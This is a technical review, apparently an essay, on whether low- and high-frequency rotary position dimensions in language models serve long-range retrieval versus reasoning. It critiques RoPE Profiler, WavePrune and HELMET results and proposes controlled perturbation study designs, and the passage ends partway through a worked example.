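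Recalling a single passphrase hardly tests binding, because the text contains only one code. With many names and numbers, binding a name to the wrong number sends the second lookup to the wrong locker. Zeroing high-frequency dimensions could therefore harm multi-hop recall at any distance, as could zeroing low-frequency ones. The outcome would also depend on which heads the researcher perturbs. Bayram's high-frequency control affected only retrieval heads, which would leave most binding heads intact.

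It is also unclear which lookup distance matters. While reading the second sentence, the model can already look back at the first and connect Mira with the code. If it does, the question needs only one lookup, and the critical distance is the one between the two facts. Varying that distance separately from the distance to the question would show which one matters.

### Small losses multiply

When Bayram zeroed 16 low-frequency dimensions per head, OLMo-2 still found 88.5% of the passphrases. If every hop succeeded with that probability and failures were independent, the score over $n$ hops would be $0.885^n$:

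| Hops | Score if failures are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.885 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.885 |

A loss of 11.5 points on single needles becomes a loss of 39 points over four hops, even though the perturbation affected each lookup equally. A researcher who compared only the two losses could easily conclude that multi-hop reasoning depends especially on these dimensions.

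The better question is whether the damage exceeds what the single-hop damage predicts. Let $s_h$ be the unperturbed accuracy on hop $h$ when the model has to answer it alone, $s_h'$ the same accuracy under the perturbation, and $m_0$ the unperturbed multi-hop accuracy. The predicted accuracy under the perturbation is

$$m_{\text{pred}}=m_0\prod_h\frac{s_h'}{s_h}.$$

For example, if $m_0$ is 0.90 and accuracy on each of two hops falls from 1.00 to 0.885, the prediction is $0.90\times0.885^2\approx0.70$. An observed score of 0.70 would be no evidence of damage beyond the single-hop losses, but a score of 0.50 would be 20 points below the prediction.

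Failures are often not independent. If both lookups fail on the same prompts, the two-hop score could stay as high as 0.885. The last two columns of the table give the limits for any pattern of failures. Asking three questions about the same text gives a more precise prediction: which locker Mira has, which code opens locker 40, and which code opens Mira's locker. The predicted two-hop score is then the share of prompts on which the perturbed model answers both single-hop questions correctly, instead of the product of the two accuracies. This accounts for prompts that are difficult for both hops, but each single-hop question has to be asked in a fresh copy of the prompt so that one answer can't help with the next.

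Even damage greater than this prediction doesn't prove that the perturbation harmed a separate mechanism for combining facts. The single-hop question gives the number 40, but in the two-hop question the model has to produce it internally, perhaps less clearly, and use it for the next lookup. That second lookup may therefore tolerate less perturbation, even if both single-hop scores are at the ceiling. Guessing, by contrast, makes the damage look smaller, because a model that fails the first hop may still pick the right code, especially when the text contains only a few.

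The test also needs more prompts than a simple comparison does. With 200 separate prompts for each score and a two-hop prediction of 0.78, the standard error of the difference between prediction and observation is about 5 percentage points, so excess damage of less than about 10 points would be hard to detect.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

If the model writes "Mira has locker 40" before it answers, the second lookup becomes a single-hop question whose key is in the nearby text. The score then measures a series of lookups and the ability to write coherent text between them. The model can also correct a mistake along the way, so the score may be higher than the product of the single-hop scores.

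Benchmarks differ in how much they let a model write. Hsieh and colleagues put the beginning of an answer into the prompt to prevent explanations. The LongBench settings in *S$^4$R* (2026) allow 32 tokens for each multi-document answer, which leaves little room for reasoning. Tao and colleagues instead used each model's highest reasoning effort. Some recent models can also chain facts without written reasoning. In *Think Fast* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on chains of five and six hops this way.

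Running both versions helps locate the damage. If a perturbed model fails when it answers directly but succeeds when it writes out the steps, it can still do the individual lookups but has trouble chaining them internally. If it fails in both versions, the written steps may show which hop went wrong. The perturbation may also damage the writing, unless the researcher applies it only while the model reads the prompt, as Jin and colleagues did.

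### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to link reasoning and retrieval to different frequencies. It defines two ways an attention head can fail, both based on the head's scores rather than the model's answers.

The first is semantic reversal. Take a query and two keys, and place both keys at the same distance $r$ from the query. Let $D(r)$ be the score of the key that wins at distance zero minus the score of the other key. A reversal occurs wherever $D(r)<0$, which means that a change of position alone has made the head prefer the other token. The second is positional insensitivity, in which moving a key by one token hardly changes its score:

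$$\frac{|S(r+1)-S(r)|}{\sqrt{\sum_p A_p^2}}<\zeta$$

Here $S$ is the score before division by $\sqrt d$, $A_p$ is the amplitude of rotary pair $p$, and $\zeta$ is a chosen threshold.

An invented example shows why avoiding one failure can make the other worse. Suppose the slow pairs contribute a constant 2 to the difference between two keys and the fastest pair contributes $a\cos r$, so $D(r)=2+a\cos r$. The last column applies the formula to $D$ instead of a single score, as Wu, Du and Peng do in their main theorem:

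| Amplitude $a$ of the fastest pair | Share of distances with a reversal | Largest normalised change per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 39% | 0.91 |

A stronger fast pair distinguishes neighbouring positions better but also reverses the preference more often. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison beyond some context length must have at least one of two failures: it doesn't distinguish neighbouring positions, or it reverses the preference. One condition is that the differences in score are roughly normally distributed over distances.

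The proof is too conservative to be of much use for current experiments. For a head with 64 pairs, a base of 500,000 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the appendix's sufficient condition for such a limit holds only from about 280 million tokens. The real limit may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that failures must occur at 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

### What 49 task settings show

Wu, Du and Peng built RoPE Profiler to measure both failures in real models. It takes queries and keys that a model computed during a normal test and recalculates their scores at other distances, without running the model again. The Semantic Score is one minus the estimated frequency of reversals, and the Positional Score is the average normalised change per token.

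They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, with 2,211 examples per model. A setting is a task at one length or difficulty. For each model, they ranked the settings on both scores, with rank 1 as the best, and combined the ranks into a relative susceptibility to semantic reversal:

$$w_S=\frac12+\frac{r_S-r_P}{2(49-1)}$$

A setting that ranks 40th on the Semantic Score and 10th on the Positional Score gets 81%. Reasoning tasks reportedly suffer mainly from semantic reversal, and retrieval tasks mainly from positional insensitivity. The two models' $w_S$ values had a rank correlation of 0.66.

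This finding is weaker than it sounds because $w_S$ compares ranks, which makes its average about 50% however rarely either failure occurs. A high value means only that a setting ranks worse on one score than on the other, so it doesn't show that reversals caused wrong answers. The tool also samples ordinary words from the question and context, so it doesn't specifically compare the needed fact with its distractors.

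Context length explains part of the pattern. In Qwen, $w_S$ for a rule-deduction task rose from 20.8% to 51.0% when the context grew from 500 to 3,000 tokens, and for the two-fact BABILong task it rose from 37.5% to 74.0% between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In both models, all the reasoning tasks at 500 tokens were on the positional side, as was a set of mixed reasoning questions at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In Llama, $w_S$ was highest on a retrieval task, NoLiMa at 16,000 tokens. The contrast between reasoning and retrieval is clearest between the longer BABILong tasks and retrieval with several keys, but even that difference may not come from reasoning itself.

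### Rescaling the high-frequency dimensions

Wu, Du and Peng then used these rankings to choose a perturbation for each setting. If $w_S$ was in the upper half, they weakened, zeroed or froze the high-frequency dimensions. Otherwise they strengthened these dimensions, multiplying their contribution to the score by up to 2.5. They perturbed the 5% of heads in which the relative strength of the high frequencies varied most between settings.

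Their "high-frequency" band is very wide, covering every pair that turns by more than about 0.8 of a cycle over the prompt. In Qwen3-8B at 16,384 tokens, that is 38 of the 64 pairs, with wavelengths of up to about 18,500 tokens. Bayram's high-frequency condition removed only the eight fastest pairs.

If reasoning suffers from semantic reversal, freezing or zeroing these pairs should improve multi-hop scores. These are the results in percent for some of the longest settings, each with 25 questions, so that one question is worth 4 points:

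| Task | Qwen: unchanged | Frozen | Zeroed | Llama: unchanged | Frozen | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 28 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| BABILong, object's location | 40 | 40 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 32 |
| BABILong, object's previous location | 32 | 32 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| BABILong, counting objects | 4 | 20 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Counting scores improved in both models, but MuSiQue scores fell slightly. Four further attempts with 10% of the heads didn't raise the MuSiQue score in either model.

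The largest reported gains are 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. Qwen's gain is the counting result in the table, where it rose from one correct answer in 25 to six. Llama's came from a task that asks for the list item directly before or after a given one, where it rose from no correct answers in 12 to three. Even if no previously correct answer became wrong, McNemar's test would give p-values of 0.06 and 0.25, without correcting for choosing the best of many results.

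Wu, Du and Peng report the best version of the perturbation for each setting, measured on the same questions they used to choose it, which inflates the gains considerably. They tried three versions in each setting, then four more on the larger set of heads in settings that didn't improve. Suppose each version changed the outcome on four of 25 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The chance of a net gain would be 31% for a single version, 68% for the best of three independent versions, and 93% for the best of seven. The real versions resemble one another, so the chances for the best of three or seven should be lower, but the reported improvements in 63% of Qwen's settings and 65% of Llama's could still be largely due to chance. Wu, Du and Peng describe the search as exploratory and acknowledge that they didn't check the chosen versions on new questions.

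The gains also don't validate the diagnosis, because the paper gives results only for the direction that the ranking recommended. Without results for the opposite direction, we can't tell whether the recommendation helped. Some smaller gains are more credible because they come from more questions. On 150 questions about the first, second or third topic of a conversation, strengthening the band raised accuracy from 58% to between 65% and 66% in Qwen at all three strengths, and from 74% to 80% in Llama at the lowest strength.

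Stronger amplification had very different effects in the two models. These scores are for the unchanged model and for a factor of 2.5:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-key retrieval, basic | 99 → 100 | 99 → 27 |
| Multi-key retrieval, easy | 96 → 97 | 83 → 0 |
| BABILong, person's location, 8,000 tokens | 92 → 96 | 96 → 0 |
| Chaining relations, 500 tokens | 96 → 96 | 52 → 56 |

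In Llama, long retrieval collapsed while short reasoning seemed unharmed, even though the perturbation strengthened the fast pairs and left the slow ones alone. The short reasoning result is weak evidence, because the relation questions that test it are true or false and Llama's 52% was already close to guessing. Qwen shows no such split between long retrieval and short reasoning.

### More than one kind of retrieval

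If retrieval suffers mainly from positional insensitivity, it should need high-frequency dimensions. In Bayram's tests, however, passphrase retrieval depended on the low-frequency ones.

The two results are compatible if retrieval combines different operations. The model can find a single passphrase by matching content alone, and slow pairs can do that. To find the item after a given one, it must also tell neighbouring positions apart, which slow pairs do poorly.

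Wu, Du and Peng's results for the neighbouring-item task in Qwen support this explanation. Zeroing the high-frequency band reduced correct answers from 11 to 4 out of 36, with losses at all three text lengths. However, the number of questions is small, and the band includes many medium-speed pairs. The result also counts against the profiler, which had ranked these three settings as the most susceptible to semantic reversal and therefore recommended weakening the dimensions that the task seems to depend on.

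## Do different long-range tasks agree about the same perturbation?

Retrieving a passphrase and finding the neighbour of a list item are both long-range tasks, yet they seem to need different dimensions. A study with only one long-range task may therefore reach a conclusion that another task would contradict. In the broadest check, Du and colleagues, who published the WavePrune method in October 2026, applied one perturbation to five models and measured its effect on six kinds of long-context task.

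As mentioned earlier, WavePrune cuts off each rotary pair's contribution beyond the pair's own wavelength:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{p} A_p\cos(\omega_p r-\varphi_p)\cdot\mathbf 1[\,r\le\lambda_p\,]$$

Each pair works as usual up to a distance of one wavelength and contributes nothing beyond it. To speed up the computation, each group of eight neighbouring pairs uses the longest wavelength in the group as a shared cutoff. In Qwen3-8B, before any rescaling for long texts, the five fastest groups stop contributing beyond 28, 160, 900, 5,063 and 28,472 tokens. When a head compares two tokens 10,000 positions apart, only the slower half of its pairs still contributes.

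Zeroing the fast pairs would also damage the heads that use them to find the previous token. WavePrune largely avoids this damage and covers every head. If the fast pairs were useful only for nearby text, their contributions at long distances would be noise, and removing them should not hurt performance on any long-range task.

### Six kinds of task in five models

The tasks come from six of the seven categories in *HELMET*, a benchmark by Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024). In recall, the model looks up an item among many similar ones in synthetic data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it answers a question from a large set of Wikipedia passages, only one or two of which contain the answer. The other four categories are ranking passages by relevance, writing answers with citations, answering questions about books and film scripts, and in-context learning, where the model classifies a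 text after reading many labelled examples. Du and colleagues left out the seventh, summarization, because they could not score it well without paying for a proprietary model as judge.

These are the changes in points after WavePrune, at 64K and 128K tokens:

| Category | Ministral3-3B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.8 / +0.1 | +5.4 / +6.7 | +1.4 / +1.8 | +10.7 / +4.2 | −4.8 / −14.1 |
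| RAG | −0.3 / −0.3 | +1.5 / +1.3 | −1.0 / −1.3 | −0.3 / 0.0 | −1.3 / −0.3 |
| Re-ranking | −0.3 / −0.9 | +6.4 / +7.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 | +1.2 / −0.4 | −7.2 / −0.5 |
| Citations | +0.4 / −0.3 | −2.6 / +1.5 | +1.0 / −0.4 | −3.4 / −3.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Long documents | +0.1 / −0.4 | +0.5 / +3.8 | +0.8 / +1.8 | +0.4 / +0.9 | −0.4 / +0.6 |
| In-context learning | +6.2 / +2.4 | +12.2 / +7.8 | 0.0 / +1.2 | +3.2 / +1.0 | −9.2 / +1.2 |

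Averaged over all categories and both lengths, the score rose by 4.3 points in Qwen3-8B and by 0.5 to 1.2 points in Ministral, Gemma and Qwen3-32B. It fell from 38.2 to 35.2 in Llama. Du and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for long-document scores, so many of the smaller changes may be noise.

The larger changes differ between tasks. In Qwen3-32B at 64K, recall rose by 10.7 points while the citation score fell by 3.4. The RAG score never changed by more than 1.5 points in any model, including the two in which recall changed most.

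Llama shows how much the choice of task matters, because each category alone would have suggested a different role for the fast pairs:

| Only readout | 64K tokens | 128K tokens | Likely conclusion about fast pairs at long distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79.6 → 74.8 | 90.3 → 76.2 | Important, especially in longer texts |
| RAG | 58.8 → 57.5 | 54.0 → 53.8 | Unimportant |
| Re-ranking | 31.4 → 24.2 | 8.6 → 8.1 | Important at 64K only |
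| Citations | 4.3 → 4.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | Unimportant |
| Long documents | 39.8 → 39.4 | 38.7 → 39.2 | Unimportant |
| In-context learning | 31.4 → 22.2 | 21.6 → 22.8 | Important at 64K only |

Du and colleagues describe Llama's drop in score as concentrated on retrieval tasks. That is accurate at 128K, where recall accounts for the whole decline in the average. At 64K, however, Llama lost more points on both in-context learning and re-ranking than on recall.

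We can learn little about the dimensions from some of the stable scores. Llama could hardly produce correct citations before the perturbation, so its citation score had almost no room to fall, and its re-ranking score at 128K had only a little more. The long-document score stayed at 39.3 when averaged over both lengths, but part of it measures word overlap with a reference answer, which Du and colleagues used in place of HELMET's more expensive grading by GPT-4o. When Yen and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring on summaries, word overlap hardly distinguished models that GPT-4o grading clearly separated. The RAG score may be stable because a model can answer some trivia questions from memory.

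The in-context learning result has a different problem, which is its low baseline. Yen and colleagues measured 81.4% and 83.9% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at 64K and 128K, whereas Du and colleagues start from 31.4% and 21.6%. Du and colleagues report using HELMET's protocol for this category and don't explain the difference. They may have tested the base model, or the prompt or answer format may have lowered the score. Either way, a nine-point drop from such a low baseline is weak evidence about how Llama normally learns from examples.

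Most of this would not have shown up in perplexity. On PG-19 books at 32K tokens, Qwen3-8B's average loss was almost the same with and without WavePrune. At the same length, its in-context learning score generally improved as Du and colleagues truncated more of the fast pairs, up to the fastest 40. They also ran eight general benchmarks, including GSM8K, and average scores rose slightly in four models. Llama, the one model that got worse at retrieval, is missing from that comparison, so we can't tell whether it also got worse on short texts.

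### Better long-context scores from a local repair

Du and colleagues suggest that WavePrune helps by repairing heads that attend to nearby tokens. One head in Qwen3-8B's first layer attends mainly to the previous token, but some of its attention leaks onto tokens at many larger distances because the rotation repeats. The fastest pair completes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so for that pair a token 45 positions back looks nearly the same as the previous one. Other pairs could distinguish the two positions, but this head actively uses only 7 of its 64 pairs. WavePrune removes the leak by stopping the fast pairs from contributing at the larger distances.

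They also prove that the problem is general in a simplified setting. If all queries are identical and all keys are identical, the score comes arbitrarily close to its maximum at infinitely many distances. With 64 active pairs, the distances guaranteed by this simple proof could be too far apart to matter in practice, so a second version relies on most pairs contributing little.

A longer text contains more of these false matches, which could explain why removing them raises long-context scores. If so, Qwen3-8B's better recall comes partly from a more reliable local operation, and the task category in which the score changed doesn't show the range at which the perturbation acted. Du and colleagues did not test how much of the gain these heads account for. They found that the window can be too short. In Qwen3-8B at 32K tokens, the HELMET score peaked when each pair kept about one full turn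 and dropped considerably when they cut the pairs off much earlier.

### A fast pair that reached 16,000 tokens

To find out why Llama lost retrieval, Du and colleagues examined the unmodified model on a 32K-token needle test with the needle near the middle. Head 21 in layer 16 attended strongly to the needle, and a single rotary pair with a wavelength of about 571 tokens drove that attention. By the wavelength formula, this is pair 22 of 64, in the faster half. The needle was about 16,000 tokens from the question, a distance over which the pair completes roughly 28 turns. WavePrune cut off the pair's contribution, and the model failed to retrieve the answer.

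A single such case refutes the rule that a pair can't support lookup beyond its wavelength. It also fits the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a head can favour any chosen distance, although here the model could not know the distance in advance. The four other models lost no recall when WavePrune cut their fast pairs. This suggests that the link between wavelength and range depends on what a model learned in training, not on RoPE alone.

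Du and colleagues describe one head in one needle example and mention similar patterns in other heads, sometimes with other pairs, but don't report how common such pairs are. They call the signal stable, which is plausible while the model writes its answer, because the pair turns by only about 6 degrees over ten tokens. But moving the needle by 286 tokens would turn the pair by half a circle and, if the content stayed the same, reverse its contribution. The needle in their example may have been at a favourable angle by chance. Several heads with different wavelengths might also together cover different distances. Repeating the test with the needle shifted in steps of about 70 tokens would help to distinguish these possibilities.

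Du and colleagues tried to restore Llama's scores by moving the cutoffs to longer distances, truncating only the fastest few pairs, applying WavePrune only to the first or last few layers, and continuing to train the model on long texts with WavePrune in place. None of these attempts brought the scores back to the baseline. Truncating only the fastest few pairs may have left pair 22 untouched. If so, Llama must also depend on other, even faster pairs at long distances, or the truncation must do harm in some other way. Restoring only pair 22 in head 21 would show how much of the loss comes from truncating that pair.

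### The Tetranacci sequence and its paired needle task

HELMET's categories differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results disagree. Du and colleagues therefore also built two synthetic tasks, one local and one long-range, and trained small GPT-2 models on them, with and without WavePrune. The training texts were 2,048 tokens long and the test texts were 4,096.

The local task is the Tetranacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous four, keeping only the last three digits:

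$$a_n=(a_{n-1}+a_{n-2}+a_{n-3}+a_{n-4})\bmod 1000$$

After 123, 456, 789 and 12, for example, the next numbers are 380 and 637. Everything needed to predict the next number is in the last few tokens. Du and colleagues discarded any sequence that started to repeat, so the model couldn't succeed by copying from earlier in the sequence.

In the long-range task, the model has to repeat a random seven-digit "magic number" hidden at a random place in web text. Only the number and the end marker count towards the loss.

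These two tasks make a cleaner contrast than passkey retrieval and perplexity do. Both use the same kind of score, and in both the researcher knows which earlier tokens determine the answer. The model can't answer either one from its knowledge of the world.

WavePrune clearly lowered the loss at 4,096 tokens on both tasks. On the Tetranacci sequence, the model's attention to tokens up to 15 positions away fell from 0.179 at the training length to 0.148 at the test length, so it kept 83%. The model with ordinary RoPE started at 0.161 and kept 77%. On the four needle-task test samples that Du and colleagues list, the loss was between 0.001 and 0.030 with WavePrune and between 4.7 and 10.8 with ordinary RoPE. Most of the WavePrune model's retrieval heads attended to the number in all four samples, whereas those of the ordinary model often did not.

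Performance improved on both tasks, so there is no dissociation here. Either task alone would have led a researcher to conclude that these small models do better without fast pairs at long distances. However, the comparison is between separately trained models, tested on texts twice as long as those in training. It explains why ordinary RoPE fails on longer texts, but it doesn't show which pairs a trained model uses within its training length. Llama, which was trained with its fast pairs available at all distances, lost retrieval under the same truncation.

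The two tasks also differ in more than distance. In the Tetranacci task, the model has to add recent numbers that appear in a fixed order, while in the needle task it only has to copy a magic number that can be anywhere in the text. Doubling the text length adds competing tokens to both tasks but increases the lookup distance only in the needle task. A sequence in which each number is the sum of four numbers from 500 places earlier would keep the arithmetic and change only the distance.

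### How well do needle scores predict other tasks?

Yen and colleagues tested whether scores on synthetic tasks can substitute for scores on realistic ones. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tasks rank the models identically, across 35 instruction-tuned models at 128K tokens. The original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with every realistic category. RULER's average score, which also covers multi-hop and counting tasks, had correlations below 0.85. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8.

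Part of the reason is the ceiling. Most models scored either perfectly or close to zero on the original needle test, so it barely separated them. These are results for six models from 2024, all at 128K tokens:

| Model | Original needle test | HELMET average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 50.7 |
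| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 47.0 |

On the needle test, five of these models get the same score and the second-best one comes last. Harder synthetic tasks, which surround the right needle with similar ones, predicted realistic performance better, and Yen and colleagues chose such tasks for HELMET's recall category. RAG tasks predicted it better still. Scores on HotpotQA questions with retrieved passages were almost linearly related to scores on questions about whole novels.

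The realistic categories don't always agree with each other either. In-context learning and citations had the weakest correlations with the rest. In-context learning can improve as the text gets longer, because a longer prompt holds more examples. Llama-3.1-8B's in-context learning score rose from 71.3% at 8K tokens to 83.9% at 128K, while its citation score fell from 36.3 to 2.9. A researcher who looked at only one of these scores could conclude that the model gets better with distance or that it gets worse, depending on the score.

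Yen and colleagues call the simple synthetic tasks poor predictors, which seems a little harsh for correlations that approach 0.8. But even a high correlation between models doesn't guarantee that two tasks will respond alike to a perturbation. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything, which alone raises the correlations, whereas a perturbation changes one model without changing its size or training. For a rough comparison, across the ten combinations of model and length in the WavePrune results, the change in recall has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the change in in-context learning, 0.47 with the change on long documents, and −0.36 with the change in citations. Ten values from five models can't give precise estimates, but the agreement looks much weaker than between the models' overall scores. RAG, the best stand-in when comparing models, was also the category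 that WavePrune affected least.

Later evidence is mixed. *REAL* (2025), a study of how to shrink the stored keys and values of long texts, compared attention behaviour on synthetic needles with attention behaviour on needles taken from real tasks. The correlation was as high as 0.90, and the synthetic version took seconds instead of hours. That supports using synthetic needles to locate attention heads, but it doesn't show that perturbing those heads would affect synthetic and real task scores equally.

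*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a method meant to improve next-token prediction with long contexts without recalling every detail. On three of RULER's needle tasks, an ordinary full-attention transformer did far better than this method, especially on long texts. Both kinds of task depend on distant text, but a good summary of that text helps with next-token prediction, while the needle tasks require copying a few tokens exactly. A perturbation could damage either ability without damaging the other.

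### Synthetic and realistic readouts

The main advantage of synthetic tasks is that the researcher knows which tokens contain the answer and how far away they are, and can change the context length without changing the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* uses a new haystack and a randomly drawn needle for every trial, so neither a fixed order of distractors nor a fixed position can explain a difference in scores. Random answers, such as Bayram's codes, also prevent the model from answering from memory.

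Most realistic tasks lack this control. In HELMET's long-document category, Yen and colleagues cut each book from the end to fit the length limit. The distance between the relevant passage and the question is usually unknown, and at shorter lengths the passage may have been cut. If a perturbation lowers the score on such a task, it could have damaged distant lookup, nearby lookup, or any other step in reading and answering.

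But a synthetic task can be too easy to be informative, because a planted fact often stands out from the text around it. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested this by putting the same key facts either into a coherent context or into unrelated essays. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M scored lower with the coherent context, by 7.9% on standard retrieval and by 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks. The paper concludes that models use the lack of coherence as a shortcut. The coherent context probably also contains more facts that resemble the right one, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a perturbation may have little effect on retrieving a fact that stands out, even if it would stop a head from distinguishing between similar facts.

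*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by adding invented facts about fictional characters to Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a novel cycle of about 2 million tokens. The model can't have learned the facts in training, and the surrounding text is continuous prose. But the method produces shorter versions by summarising parts of the novels, so changing the length also changes the text.

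HELMET's RAG tasks offer another compromise. For three of the four question sets, Yen and colleagues put the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions among other passages on the same topic, so the lookup distance is known and the questions and distractors are still realistic. Du and colleagues report only the average over these positions. Splitting their RAG scores by position would show whether the small overall changes combine a loss at long distances with a gain at short ones.

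## How should a study be designed to tell a real split from an artefact?

To show that some dimensions are long-range, a study has to find that perturbing them harms distant lookup more than nearby lookup, and that perturbing other dimensions equally strongly does not. It therefore has to independently vary the operation the model performs, the lookup distance, the frequency band perturbed, and the strength of the perturbation. The settings and results in the worked example are invented, but the findings of named studies are real.

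### Five questions about one text

A model with 128 dimensions per head reads texts of about 6,000 tokens, well within its trained length, so no rotary pair reaches an unfamiliar angle. Each text is a longer version of the earlier locker prompt, with a list of cleaning days added to each entry:

> [about 1,700 tokens from a book] Locker 12 opens with 7KQ2M; its cleaning days are 3, 10, 17, 24. Locker 40 opens with P4X9D; its cleaning days are 5, 11, 17, 23. [about 4,000 tokens from the book] Locker 52 opens with H8T3W; its cleaning days are 2, 10, 18, 26. Locker 77 opens with Z6B1N; its cleaning days are 1, 6, 11, 16. [about 50 tokens from the book]

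The researcher then asks one of five questions:

| Question | Distance | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which code opens locker 52? | Near | Find the right entry and copy an arbitrary string |
| Which code opens locker 40? | Far | The same, from about 4,000 tokens away |
| What is the next cleaning day for locker 52? | Near | Find the right entry and continue the series (34) |
| What is the next cleaning day for locker 40? | Far | The same, from about 4,000 tokens away (29) |
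| What is the capital of Japan? | None | Read the question and answer from stored knowledge |

Comparing far with near isolates the effect of distance, and the question about Japan checks for general damage. The next cleaning day doesn't appear in the text, so the model can't copy it, and comparing codes with cleaning days shows whether the damage is limited to copying. The book text can also be used to measure perplexity with no extra work.

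The researcher rotates the codes and locker numbers through all four places and adds similar lockers close to the question until the near and far baselines are both about 80%.

The researcher tests the model on each question once without perturbation, then again after zeroing low-frequency, high-frequency or randomly chosen pairs of dimensions, at doses such as 8, 16, 32 and 48 dimensions per head. A pattern that appears at only one dose may just mean that the model has started to fail on one task but not the other. The perturbation covers all the retrieval heads, because perturbing only some of them can hide a real effect. The researcher identifies these heads using equal numbers of near and far prompts, so that the selection doesn't favour heads that specialise in distant lookup.

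The researcher chooses the heads, the number of added lockers and the main dose on one set of texts, then tests those choices, unchanged, on new texts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Raj chose steering strengths that were supposed to lower the score on any of three general benchmarks by at most one percentage point. On new data the behavioural effects held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets, but only 37.5% of the chosen settings again passed both the behavioural test and the benchmark test. The benchmark test was strict, since even the lower confidence limit had to stay within one point, but the result suggests that fresh data matter most for claims about what a perturbation leaves intact.

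The main score is the log-probability of the correct answer, and the study also reports exact-match accuracy. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used both scores on GPT-2 small because accuracy alone was too close to its limits, at 99.5% on a copying task and 0.0% on arithmetic. Scoring log-probability is also less noisy than grading a sampled answer. In a simple example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), scoring the probability of the answer reduces the variance of the average score by two thirds.

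### Perturbations of equal size

Zeroing 32 slow dimensions removes as many coordinates as zeroing 32 fast ones, but the two perturbations may disturb the heads to very different degrees. One remedy is to match the norm that each removes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes adding components to the control set in random order until removing them takes away as much norm as the main perturbation, within a set tolerance.

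For attention dimensions, norm is an imperfect measure of size, because a large coordinate may add nearly the same amount to every token's score, which barely changes the attention weights. It is better to match the average relative change in each head's output $o_t$ over $T$ tokens:

$$\Delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert o'_t-o_t\rVert}{\lVert o_t\rVert}$$

In the example, zeroing 32 low-frequency dimensions changes the output by 20%, while zeroing 32 high-frequency ones changes it by only 8%. Zeroing 56 high-frequency dimensions changes it by 20%, so the main comparison is between 32 low-frequency dimensions and 56 high-frequency ones. The researcher should measure this change, $\Delta$, on ordinary text without lockers, because a perturbation that breaks distant lookup changes the heads' output specifically on the far questions, and matching on those questions would hide part of the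 effect.

Two perturbations that are the same size at one layer can differ in size at later layers. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) displaced a model's internal vectors by the same distance, either by rotating them or by rescaling them. Both displacements were 5.0 at the first perturbed layer but had grown to 123.8 and 38.9, respectively, by the last. Raj therefore also used a control matched on how much it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. If a result holds under one kind of matching but not the other, the size of the perturbation may still explain it.

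### Random draws, other heads and the code

A second control zeroes the same low-frequency dimensions in other heads of the same layers. A third zeroes random pairs from outside the low-frequency band, again matched for size. A single random draw is not enough, because draws differ. If $k$ of $B$ random draws have at least as large an effect as the chosen dimensions, Huang's p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

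*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering, uses 20 draws for each type of control, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Getting below 0.01 takes at least 100 draws. Huang could use 1,000 because the study measured each head's effect separately and then averaged the effects over random sets of heads. That shortcut is risky here, since in Bayram's study the effect appeared only when many heads lost dimensions together. Each draw therefore needs its own run, though only at the main dose.

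The code needs testing too. Huang found that an existing program for zeroing single heads applied the zeroing after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of the corrected version (correlation 0.057), and the two versions had none of their top five heads in common. For attention dimensions, the most likely mistakes are confusing storage order with frequency order and zeroing keys in models where several heads share them. Zeroing the queries instead avoids the second mistake and removes the same terms from the score.

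A simple test is to run the perturbation code with a change that should have no effect, such as replacing each value with itself. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes four such runs in every condition. A control perturbation, however, should have some effect. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from a model's internal state, the wording of 42 of 50 answers changed, which showed that the control had affected the model. The behaviour under study stayed about as frequent.

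### Two models that look the same

Suppose two invented models, A and B, give these results in the usual comparison:

| Readout | Perturbation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey at 4,000 tokens | None | 99% | 99% |
| Passkey at 4,000 tokens | Low-frequency | 31% | 31% |
| Passkey at 4,000 tokens | Random | 98% | 98% |
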